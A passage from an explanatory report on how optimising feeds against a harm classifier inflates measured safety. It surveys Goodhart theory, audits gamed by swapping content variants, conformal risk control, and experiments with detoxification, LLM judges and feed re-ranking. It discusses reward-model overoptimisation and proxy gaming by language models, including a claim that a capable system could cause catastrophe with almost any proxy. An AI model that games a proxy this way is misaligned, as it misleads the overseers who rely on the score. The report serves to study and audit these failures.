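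With a finite list of policies, the result is milder. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but safe proxy exists for any finite list of policies that aren't all alike. A platform choosing between five tested rankings might have such a proxy in its classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't show that a hackable proxy will lead to harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a proxy also counts as hackable if it undervalues some very good policy that a search guided by the proxy would be unlikely to find anyway.

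A second group of results describes what happens on average as selection gets stricter. These papers study maximising a proxy for a goal. Here the goal is harmlessness and the proxy is a low harm score, so a large error means a harmful post with a very low score. The outcome depends most on the error's tail, meaning how often extreme errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed several distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions for language-model training, and Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that error is independent of the goal.

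| Assumptions | As selection gets stricter | Result by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and error normal, possibly correlated; goal varies more than error | The goal keeps improving | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Goal has no upper limit; independent error with very thin tails | The goal keeps improving without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Goal uniform between 0 and 1; independent exponential error | The goal improves, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
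| Goal uniform between 0 and 1; independent power-law error (large errors fairly common) | The goal improves, then falls back to where it started | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Independent heavy-tailed error; goal with much thinner tails | All gains vanish in the limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Exponential goal; power-law error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest | The goal falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

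The proxy rises in every row, so a platform that watches only its own measured harm can't tell which row it is in.

The normal case is the 0.6 model again. Among the 1% of posts with the lowest scores, the correlation between score and harm drops from 0.77 to 0.36. The score still works for these posts, which are on average 2.67 below the mean in score and 1.60 below it in harm, so harm still falls by 0.6 for each 1.0 fall in score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the ranking failed from a weak correlation among the posts that a platform shows.

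Heavy-tailed errors change the result because, if large errors are much more common than exceptionally good posts, an extremely low harm score is most likely a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are like this. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than about the best 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%.

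Harm scores normally lie between 0 and 1, which limits how large their errors can be, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded proxy prevents the failure they describe. But harmlessness is bounded too, since a post can't be better than harmless. Once most of a feed is harmless, pushing the average score lower mainly selects for errors in the scores. The rows with a bounded goal therefore match moderation more closely than the normal model, which lets harm fall without end. Judging by those rows, the first rounds of optimisation bring most of the benefit.

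The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues say it doesn't seem to hold in practice for language models. On a platform, the people who post the worst material may have the most reason to disguise it, which would bring the feed closer to the last row of the table, where the classifier is most mistaken about the most harmful posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that with this kind of dependence, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer.

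The shape of the decline also varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* credits Khalaf and colleagues with identifying four patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed results for another type of error (log-normal) and found that the goal rose, fell and rose again, although they warn that this numerical result may not be reliable. So a platform that sees true harm start to rise can't be sure that the last setting before the rise was the best one.

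The usual advice is to limit the optimisation, and this has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can improve on the present situation if the system is sufficiently constrained. It also finds that a sufficiently capable system would cause a catastrophe with nearly any proxy. Both results concern what is possible for very general agents, and they don't show how much optimisation is too much for a platform.

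El-Mhamdi and Hoang's small simulation of a recommender illustrates how abrupt the failure can be. A user's tastes drift towards whatever the system shows, and the measure used to choose the system understates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8, slightly better than in the 0.6 model. The candidate with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but 986 on true satisfaction, where the best available candidate would have scored 56,539.

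## Lowering the score by showing another version of the same content

A platform can often present the same content in several ways, such as by changing a video's thumbnail or caption, picking one of several near-identical posts, or attaching a different automatic summary to a link. If the harm classifier scores these variants differently, the platform can lower its measured harm by switching variants, while users see as much harmful content as before. H is then zero in the fraction H ÷ (H + E) from the previous section, because the variants are equally harmful and the whole difference in score is error.

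Burnat and Davidson, of the University of Bath, model this in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* as a game with two moves. An auditor publishes a way of scoring variants and a budget, which is the highest average score it will accept. The platform then divides its views among the variants to maximize its utility, such as watch time, while keeping the average score within the budget. They built the model in response to British and EU online-safety rules that increasingly treat such figures as evidence of compliance.

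### Grouping variants into classes

A semantic class is a set of variants that the auditor treats as the same content. To build the classes, the auditor lists the kinds of change it will consider, such as new captions or spellings, and the attributes that a change must preserve, such as who the target is and whether the post is a threat. People then rate how confident they are that each pair of variants has the same meaning, and the auditor links the pairs whose ratings reach a threshold. Variants joined by a chain of links form a class. Long chains are risky because each step can look reasonable while the variants at the two ends differ in how harmful they are. Burnat and Davidson recommend that auditors publish the longest chain and the weakest link in each class.

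Their example of a class is four sentences that declare hatred of women, using the verbs hate, despise, detest and loathe. The sentences come from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a public suite of 29 tests for English hate-speech classifiers, built after a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of 16 non-governmental organisations. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and each covers one form of expression, such as threats, slurs or altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the final set contains 3,728.

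The results suggest that a platform would have many low-scoring variants to choose from. When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective API in December 2020, it caught 98.6% of openly hateful sentences, but only 74.3% of hateful sentences with missing letters and 68.2% of those with digits in place of letters. One model built on BERT, an early language model, caught 88.6% of openly hateful sentences and 43.9% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters. The tests don't all use the same underlying sentences, and current classifiers may do better.

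An auditor can't assume that a translated caption belongs in the same class as the original. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out two of the original HateCheck tests, on reclaimed slurs and on slurs that have a second, innocent meaning, because these have no direct equivalent in most of the languages.

### Why scoring each variant fails

Burnat and Davidson want an audit metric to have two properties. Manipulation invariance means the measured score depends only on how many views each class gets, not on which variants within the class get them. Certification means the measured score gives an upper bound on true harm, whatever the platform does.

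A harm metric that scores each variant directly isn't invariant to which variant the platform shows. Suppose a class has two variants, which score 0.95 and 0.15. Measured harm is 0.95 if the platform shows only the first and 0.15 if it shows only the second. The class gets all the views in both cases, so an invariant metric would have the same value in both. The same argument applies to any class in which two variants have different scores.

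The fix is to give every variant the highest score in its class, a rule that Burnat and Davidson call the semantic envelope. Both variants then count as 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them.

Any rule that gives a whole class one score is invariant, so the choice of the maximum needs a further reason. Burnat and Davidson also require that the rule never score a variant lower than the classifier did. A class's common score must then be at least as high as the highest score the classifier gave any variant in it. The maximum is the least conservative invariant rule that meets this requirement, since every other such rule gives each class the same score or a higher one.

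The class mean is also invariant, but it would score both variants 0.55, which lowers the score of the variant that the classifier had recognised as harmful. If the platform can add variants to a class, it can lower the mean further by adding low-scoring ones. One variant at 0.95 and nine at 0.15 have a mean of 0.23, while their maximum is still 0.95.

### The ceiling on true harm

To calculate the largest share of views that harmful content could have had, the auditor first finds the highest score in each harmful class. The lowest of these scores is called the coverage. If three harmful classes have maximum scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, the coverage is 0.85. Under the maximum rule, every view of harmful content then counts as at least 0.85. If the average over all views is 0.20, harmful content had at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 of the views, or 23.5%.

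This assumes that the auditor has labelled every class correctly. Allowing for mistakes, the bound is

true harm ≤ measured score ÷ coverage + labelling error

where labelling error is the share of views that went to variants whose true status differs from their class's label. The bound holds for every way of dividing the views, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the platform wants.

A ceiling on harmful content's share of views is useful only if it is below 100%. With direct scoring, coverage has to be the lowest score of any harmful variant. If that score is 0.10 and the budget is 0.20, the ceiling is 200%.

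### The catalogue at a budget of 0.20

Burnat and Davidson's main example is an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful classes. Each harmful class has an original and a variant that is equally harmful but scores much lower. At a budget of 0.20, only two entries affect the result. The harmless item with the highest utility has a score of 0.14 and a utility of 0.66, and the variant in the first harmful class has a score of 0.15 and a utility of 0.82.

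With direct scoring, the platform can give the harmful variant every view and still be under budget. With the class mean, that variant counts as 0.55, so the platform has to mix it with the harmless item to stay within budget. If h is the harmful variant's share of views, the mix reaches the budget when 0.14(1 − h) + 0.55h = 0.20, which gives h = 0.146. With the class maximum, the variant counts as 0.95 and h falls to 0.074.

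| Scoring rule | True harm | Ceiling from the bound | Platform's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.000 | 2.000 (no use) | 0.820 |
| Class mean | 0.146 | 0.421 | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.074 | 0.235 | 0.672 |

Direct scoring has no effect on the platform here, because the variant it would choose without an audit is already under budget. A stricter budget of 0.10 doesn't help either, because the platform switches to another harmful variant that scores exactly 0.10, and true harm stays at 1.000. Under the maximum rule, the same budget brings true harm to zero.

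The 0.074 figure depends on the platform's goal. A platform trying to show as much harmful content as possible could reach 0.188 under the maximum rule by combining the lowest-scoring harmless item with the harmful class whose maximum is 0.85. It could reach the ceiling of 0.235 only if harmless items scored zero.

The results also depend on the assumption about engagement that every harmful variant in the catalogue has higher utility than every harmless item. If the reverse were true, the platform would show only harmless items under any of the three rules.

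The platform in this model games the audit deliberately, but ordinary demotion could have the same result. If utility stands for predicted engagement, the demotion formula from the first section ranks one of the low-scoring harmful variants first in this catalogue for any weight λ below 4.2. An audit that used the same scores would then report low harm.

### Random catalogues and HateCheck sentences

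To check that the result wasn't specific to one catalogue, Burnat and Davidson generated 500 more at random, each with five harmless and five harmful classes. At a budget of 0.20, mean true harm was 1.00 with direct scoring, 0.266 with the class mean and 0.116 with the maximum. The difference between direct scoring and the maximum exceeded 0.76 in every catalogue. The platform's mean utility was 0.887 with direct scoring and 0.684 with the maximum, so a platform would have a reason to prefer direct scoring, the weaker audit.

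These 500 results are less varied than they might seem because the same program built every catalogue. It always gave harmful classes a low-scoring variant with slightly higher utility than the original, and it kept coverage at 0.75 or more. The experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on particular numbers within this design, but it can't show how often real content fits the design.

Another example uses three harmful classes of three sentences each and one harmless class, all taken from HateCheck. Burnat and Davidson assigned the scores by a rule instead of running a classifier, and the three sentences in each harmful class score 0.92, 0.64 and 0.37. At a budget of 0.20, true harm was 0.472 with direct scoring and 0.172 with the maximum. Direct scoring does better here than in the catalogue because even the lowest-scoring harmful sentence is above the budget, so the platform has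 to mix in harmless content. Direct scoring fails completely only when some harmful variant scores at or below the budget.

Burnat and Davidson also checked the mathematics by computer. In a model with six variants, they tried all 53,130 ways of dividing the views in steps of 5%, and none broke the bound under the maximum rule. This supports the proof, but like the other examples, the check used no data from a real platform.

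### The difficulty of applying it

The examples may understate the drawbacks of the maximum rule. In the main catalogue every harmless class has only one variant, so the rule never raises a harmless score. Real harmless content also comes in many versions, and a false alarm on one version would raise the score of the whole class. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective API correctly passed only 15.6% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. If enough harmless classes scored above the budget, a platform could fail the audit without showing anything harmful.

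If the auditor links variants too readily, it puts harmful and harmless content in the same class. But if it is too strict, a low-scoring harmful variant becomes its own class, and the platform can use it as before. In the six-variant model, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful class in two and cut coverage from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, this would raise the ceiling from 23.5% to 200%. The model excludes new variants that fall outside the published kinds of change, and lobbying by the platform over what those kinds should be.

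One badly covered class makes the bound useless. If the classifier scores every variant in one harmful class at 0.05 or less, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is at least 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the maximum score of each harmful class and leaving badly covered classes out of the overall bound until the classifier improves. The auditor would then also have to count the views of those classes, because otherwise the platform could move all its views to them.

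The labelling error is even harder to control. If annotators label 1,000 variants and put one harmful variant in a class labelled harmless, the average error is 0.1%, but a platform that shows only this variant has a true harm of 100%. Burnat and Davidson therefore reject average agreement between annotators for the error term and ask for an error bound that holds for each variant. Agreement on HateCheck was very high, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on 22 of the original 3,901 sentences. Röttger and colleagues dropped those sentences and 151 others from the same templates, but an auditor can't drop disputed posts from people's feeds.

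True harm can exceed the measured score divided by coverage only if a class labelled harmless contains a harmful variant. A harmless variant in a class labelled harmful just makes that ceiling higher than necessary. Annotators would therefore have to check the classes labelled harmless, which on most platforms contain nearly everything. Burnat and Davidson ask for at least three annotators per variant and estimate about an hour of work for a class of 20, but they haven't tried the procedure. Three annotators give a weak guarantee, because even if they all agree, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 63%. Lowering that limit below 18%, the figure in one of their worked examples, takes 16 unanimous annotators.

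An error rate of 18% per variant also limits the damage only on average, and only if the platform doesn't know which labels are wrong. If 20 variants are labelled harmless and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 98%. A platform that found a harmful variant could direct all the views to it.

An auditor with good labels may not need the classifier's scores. The auditor must already know which classes are harmful to calculate coverage, and how many views each class got to apply the maximum rule, so it could just add up the views of the harmful classes. In the catalogue this would give the true harm, 0.074, whereas the bound only limits it to 0.235 or less. Burnat and Davidson's proof starts from this count and then replaces it with the looser measured score ÷ coverage. The scores are still useful if the platform discloses only a total, or if much of the content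 has no label yet, though in the second case the auditor has to guess the coverage. Grouping variants is worthwhile with or without the scores, because one verdict then applies to every version of the same content.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that also promises a ceiling on harm. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, applied it to video recommendations, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Harm in their study is the share of recommended videos that a user flags as unwanted, which isn't the same as breaking a policy. A model predicts which videos a user will flag, and a filter removes those with a predicted risk above a threshold. To set the threshold, the platform uses past records from n users and makes the filter stricter until

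n ÷ (n + 1) × average share flagged + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 99 users and a target of 5%, the average share flagged in the records must be 4.04% or less. The expected share for a new user is then at most 5%, however bad the model's predictions are. With a worse model, the filter has to remove more videos. The harm is measured from users' flags, and the model's scores are used only to choose which videos to remove, so this isn't double use.

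The guarantee requires the calibration records and the later recommendations to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them at random would make no difference. A platform breaks this requirement if it switches variants after calibration. For example, it could calibrate the filter with the original captions, then use captions with a lower predicted risk. More unwanted videos would pass the filter at the same threshold, and the share flagged could exceed the target. Recalibrating could correct this, but only after users had seen and flagged the videos, and the platform could then change the captions again.

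Even a change that nobody intended as manipulation broke the guarantee in one of De Toni and colleagues' experiments. Their system filled the gaps left by the filter with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged. Users occasionally flag such videos on a second viewing, which pushed the share of unwanted videos above the target. The guarantee held again when the system reused only videos that the user had watched for some time on the first viewing.

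Flags are also an incomplete measure of harm. The study looked only at users who had flagged at least one video, and over 95% of them had flagged fewer than 1% of the videos they saw, perhaps partly because flagging took several taps. A platform could therefore lower its measured harm by making the flag button harder to find.

Organised users can distort the measure in the other direction. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, simulated groups that flag videos to disrupt everyone's recommendations. Their flags raise the measured harm in the calibration records, so the system filters more strictly for all users. If 1% of the users in the records flag everything they see, a 5% target becomes about 4% for everyone else, and a 1% target becomes almost zero. The ceiling on harm still holds, but the recommendations get worse. A group of about 40 users,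 1% of the total, reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 20% for other users. Up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones people had already seen.

The worst case requires the group to know the system's internal risk scores, so it can flag the videos the filter would remove last. Flagging the most-liked videos doesn't require the scores but does less damage. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of their videos, ranking quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and about 2% if they didn't. The groups also couldn't suppress a chosen category of video, because flagging that category reduced its exposure no more than flagging videos at random.

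To counter the attack, De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate threshold for each user, so that a group's flags affect only its own members' feeds. In their simulation, this removed about 99% of the repeated videos the attack had caused. The method requires enough data on each user. With n records from a user, the formula can't meet a target below 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 records. Separate thresholds also don't protect against a platform changing captions after calibration, because the new captions can get past every user's filter.

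## Experiments that checked an optimised score against people

The last two sections relied mainly on formulas, invented catalogues and simulations. Researchers have also optimised real systems for a score and then asked people to judge the results. These experiments covered language models, search systems and social media feeds.

### Toxicity scores for generated text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write less toxic text. One method removed every training document that Perspective API scored above a threshold for toxicity. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, 22% of the documents remained. Another method filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the filter accepted the first one that a second toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring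 one if none scored that low.

Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and checked whether any scored above 0.5 on Perspective. With toxic prompts, this happened 87% of the time for the original model and 8% of the time when they filtered both the training data and the output. With harmless prompts, the rate fell from 44% to 1%. They used Perspective both to filter the training data and to test the model, which is equivalent to using one classifier to train a ranking and audit it. To avoid this with the output filter, they chose a different classifier.

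They then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three annotators per continuation. By these ratings, the text became less toxic, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too. But after the strongest interventions, most continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms, and many of these mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter.

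So after the optimisation, a high score was a less reliable sign of toxicity. Some of this decline would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged text as real toxicity becomes rarer.

The errors that Welbl and colleagues describe are false alarms, which make the remaining toxicity look worse than it is, so they aren't evidence that the filters hid harm. Hidden harm would be toxic text with a low score, and the study wasn't designed to look for it. The annotators were given extra high-scoring text, because a random sample would have had very little, and this left fewer low-scoring texts in the sample. The annotators also often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

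False alarms can also create differences between groups that human raters don't find. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, the strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation with a high Perspective toxicity score 22% of the time, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. When people rated 100 continuations per group, average toxicity was 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors at least as large as the averages. An auditor who relied on Perspective would have reported a gap that the human ratings don't support.

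A score can also favour the same method overall as people do but fail to identify where that method does better. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two prompts that asked a language model to rewrite harmful sentences. One allowed it to rewrite the whole sentence, and the other marked the harmful words and told it to change only those. Nothing was trained or tuned to improve a score. Thirty-one people compared the two rewrites of 60 sentences. The whole-sentence version was the most common choice for 39 sentences, the narrow edit for 15, and neither for six.

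For 30 of the sentences, Park also ranked the rewrites automatically by a weighted sum of the fall in Perspective score and the similarity to the original. With a weight of 0.6 on toxicity, the narrow edit won 30% of the comparisons, close to the 25% it won when people judged the full set. But this result depended on the weight, as the narrow edit won 23.3% when only toxicity counted and 86.7% when only similarity did.

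Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judged all 60 pairs and also preferred whole-sentence rewriting overall. However, people's preferences depended on the kind of sentence. They were almost evenly split on the sentences Park classed as strongly harmful, preferring the whole-sentence version for 13 and the narrow edit for 14. In the mild group, they preferred the whole-sentence version by 26 to 1. Neither model's choices differed much between the groups. Park assigned the sentences to groups without independent validation, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, an auditor who checks a classifier only against a platform-wide total could miss a similar disagreement between the classifier and people on one kind of content.

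### Curves of proxy and reference scores

Finding when a score began to mislead requires measurements during optimisation, not only before and after it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 paper cited earlier for its example about answer length, did this for language models. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The experimenters used its labels to train smaller proxy models, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

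They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The change in the gold score then follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises until d = α ÷ 2β, then falls, and is back where it started at d = α ÷ β. If the model instead learns from the proxy by reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more labels, delayed or reduced the damage.

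A platform would want to find the setting where the true reward peaks, but it can't do so from the proxy score, which keeps rising. Some systems have no useful peak. In the legal-reasoning experiment from *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing.

The gold model also isn't a person. If it makes the same mistakes as the proxy, both will give high scores to text that people would reject, and the curve will look better than it should. The feed experiments below each used fixed ranking rules and didn't vary their strength, so they can't show where a platform's peak would be.

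### Search systems with one model as ranker and judge

Search is closer to a social media feed than text generation is, because a search system ranks existing documents. Researchers usually evaluate a search system by having people grade each result's relevance to the query. Language models can now do this grading cheaply, but developers also use them to rank the results.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested what happens when language models both rank search results and judge the rankings. They used data from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The language-model judges were significantly biased towards rankers that were also built on language models. They also graded more leniently than people did, and had trouble distinguishing systems whose performance differed by a small but statistically significant amount.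 A preliminary test found no evidence that the judges were biased for or against AI-written documents. The bias towards language-model rankers could therefore also occur on a platform where people write all the posts.

An experiment by Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. They took the results of 75 systems from a 2024 TREC task and re-sorted each system's passages using grades from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade a passage's relevance. They then evaluated the new order twice, once with the same UMBRELA grades and once with human grades. They measured quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for relevant passages near the top.

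Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 when graded by UMBRELA, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when graded by humans. The near-perfect scores are unsurprising, since sorting a list by a set of grades puts it in the best order according to those grades. A system could lose points only for relevant passages it had failed to retrieve.

Re-sorting consistently improved the human-judged scores, so developers would have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA scored the results too high, by more than 0.23 for each of the twelve systems. Double use may not explain all of that gap, because a lenient judge would give high scores to any system.

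The exaggeration would matter less if UMBRELA still put the systems in the right order. Clarke and Dietz checked this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (The systems at the top are the best ones by human grades.)

| Systems compared | Tau before re-sorting | Tau after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
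| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Across 60 systems, the share of pairs on which UMBRELA and people disagreed rose from about 8% to 18%. Among the best systems, most of the disagreement existed before any re-sorting, so double use added to a problem UMBRELA already had. After re-sorting, tau for the top five was −0.40, meaning that UMBRELA and people disagreed on about seven of the ten possible pairs. That figure is uncertain because people had graded only 27 of the 301 queries and the best systems were very close together.

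Clarke's team had also entered two systems in the task. It designed the first to exploit the automatic evaluation, by pooling results from 15 preliminary searches and having GPT-4o grade them. This system came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team gave GPT-4o a different published prompt, so doing well by UMBRELA's grades didn't require UMBRELA's exact instructions. The second system re-ranked the task's baseline results with a language model, which moved them from 9th to 4th by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. Both systems ranked high by UMBRELA's grades, but only the second also ranked high by human grades.

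### Re-ranked social media feeds

In feed experiments, researchers often measure success by surveying users. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of American volunteers in the summer before the 2024 election. GPT-3.5 checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or support for partisan violence, and posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. In one experiment the extension moved these posts down the feed for a week, and in a second it inserted extra ones. Each experiment had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

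| Difference from the control group | Fewer polarising posts (727 people) | More polarising posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising posts seen, by GPT-3.5's scores | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, survey in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
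| Sadness, survey in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Only the change in exposure was measured with the scores used for ranking. The other results come from participants' own answers, which all moved in the direction that the change in exposure would predict. Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The effect on emotions didn't last, though, as there was no significant difference in the survey after the experiment.

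The surveys support the claim that the re-ranking affected people, but they can't confirm the measured 91.2% fall in exposure to polarising posts. A post that GPT-3.5 failed to recognise as polarising kept its place and was also missing from the count. Posts could be missed in at least two other ways. A smaller model first picked out the political posts, and in a test on 300 posts it found 90.5% of those that people considered political. And if GPT-3.5 took more than eight seconds to answer, the system recorded the attitude in question as absent. If the whole process caught 80% of the posts that careful judges would call polarising and left the other 20% in place, the true fall in exposure would be 73%.

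The effect sizes don't closely follow the exposure figures either. A 91.2% fall in exposure went with a 2.11-degree change in warmth, while a rise of only 23.1% went with a 2.48-degree change. This could be because the inserted posts came from the 100 highest-scoring ones available. It could also be chance, since the confidence intervals in both experiments run from nearly zero to more than four degrees. Either way, the exposure figure alone isn't enough to work out the effect on people.

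Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, but have so far reported no exposure figure. They changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election, and tested five ranking algorithms against a control group of 2,729. Two of the algorithms ranked posts and comments by Perspective scores. One, with 1,312 users, moved up items that scored high for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other, with 1,400 users, did this and also moved down items that scored high for things such as insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.

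The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, based on how people said they felt about supporters of each party. The algorithm that also demoted toxic items reduced the index by a statistically significant 0.042 standard deviations. The algorithm that only promoted bridging items had no significant effect. The results for the two groups weren't statistically distinguishable, so this doesn't establish that demoting toxic items made the difference. Across all five algorithms, the average reduction was 0.027 standard deviations. This included narrowing the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

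These outcomes are independent of the ranking scores, but they measure attitudes instead of exposure to harm. The survey asked whether people had recently seen something that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues combined those answers with answers about useful information and meaningful connections into one index, so it doesn't show whether people in the toxicity group saw less harm. The planned figures for the average toxicity of posts seen will appear in a companion study. If these come from Perspective, they will have the same weakness as Piccardi and colleagues' 91.2%. They could also miss some of the feed, because the extension didn't move uncaptioned photos and videos.

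Stray and colleagues also dropped several classifiers after finding faults in them. Those for profanity, sexual content and flirtation flagged too many constructive posts. Another was supposed to detect nuance, but when the team checked what its scores were picking up, they found that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If they had kept it, the ranking would have favoured long comments, and a report based on its scores would have shown a more nuanced feed.

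A third experiment checked its ranking against labels and involved no users. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, drew lists of 20 YouTube videos from a labelled collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the videos in each list two at a time, using their text descriptions, and the system moved those it judged more harmful towards the end. The researchers then used the labels to score each list's new order from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible), giving most of the weight to the first few places.

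Re-ranking raised this score from about 0.87 to 0.95 when 10% of the videos were harmful, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 when half were. Both starting scores are roughly what a random order would give. The study's simpler measure, the share of harmless videos among the first five, is harder to trust because it starts at 70.5% and 74.8% for the same two sets of lists, where a random order would give about 90% and 50%.

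How independent this check was depends on who made the labels. The paper that introduced the collection lists domain experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo as annotators. If the labels that Oak and colleagues used drew on GPT-4 Turbo's annotations, OpenAI made both the ranker and one source of the labels used to check it. That wouldn't explain the whole result, because Mistral, a small model from another developer, scored only about 10% lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo and did better than Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool.

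In the same study, Perspective ranked unusually well on a set of online comments that Jigsaw had labelled for toxicity, and Oak and colleagues suspect it had been trained on those comments. The second classifier that Welbl and colleagues used to filter their model's output was trained on comments from the same site, so it may have been less independent of Perspective than they intended.

### From generated text to existing posts

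The best-of-n curve is a better guide to feeds than the reinforcement-learning curve, because best-of-n sampling and ranking both choose from existing text, whereas a model that learns from a score can end up writing text unlike anything a person would post. How far a feed moves along the curve depends partly on how many posts it can choose from. The browser extensions in the feed experiments rearranged only a few dozen posts at a time. A platform can choose from many more, so it may be able to push its scores higher than these experiments did, and further from what people think.

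The false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found may be less common on a platform. They point out that Perspective was trained on comments from online discussions, so text written by a language model is outside its intended use. Ordinary posts are much closer to its training data. Also, if a platform removes everything its classifier flags, the errors left in the feed are harmful posts the classifier missed, and a finding about high-scoring text is little help in estimating how many there are.

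Neither kind of experiment measures how the people who write posts would respond to a change in ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform ranked constructive posts higher, creators would write more of them. Creators might also learn which harmful posts score well. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers gives creators little reason to do either.

The search experiments are the closest match, since one model both ranked existing documents and graded the results, and people then checked those results. Feeds could plausibly follow the same pattern, with a real improvement that the score exaggerates. The size of the exaggeration will probably differ, because relevant passages are common in search results and harmful posts are rare in most feeds. Pinterest's filtering experiment, described earlier, compared the filtering scores with separate labels on a real feed, and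 the estimated falls were larger by the scores. But a language model produced those labels. None of these experiments had people judge random samples of views from a feed with and without re-ranking by a harm classifier.

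## Public harm figures from deployed platforms

Platforms' public figures about harm come from three kinds of instrument: counts of what the company's own detection systems caught, labelled random samples of views, and user reports or surveys. A figure involves double use if the instrument that produced it also shaped the feed. Companies usually explain only part of how they produced a figure, and say little about whether the same instrument shaped the feed.

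No public evidence proves that a large platform has reported harm figures measured with the same classifier that ranked its feed. At least two sets of figures may have been produced this way, YouTube's 2019 claim about borderline videos and Meta's prevalence figures from the first half of 2026 onwards. The documented cases are experiments, including Pinterest's filtering test, described earlier, and one on a Meta system meant to stop people copying users' data.

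### What the proactive rate leaves out

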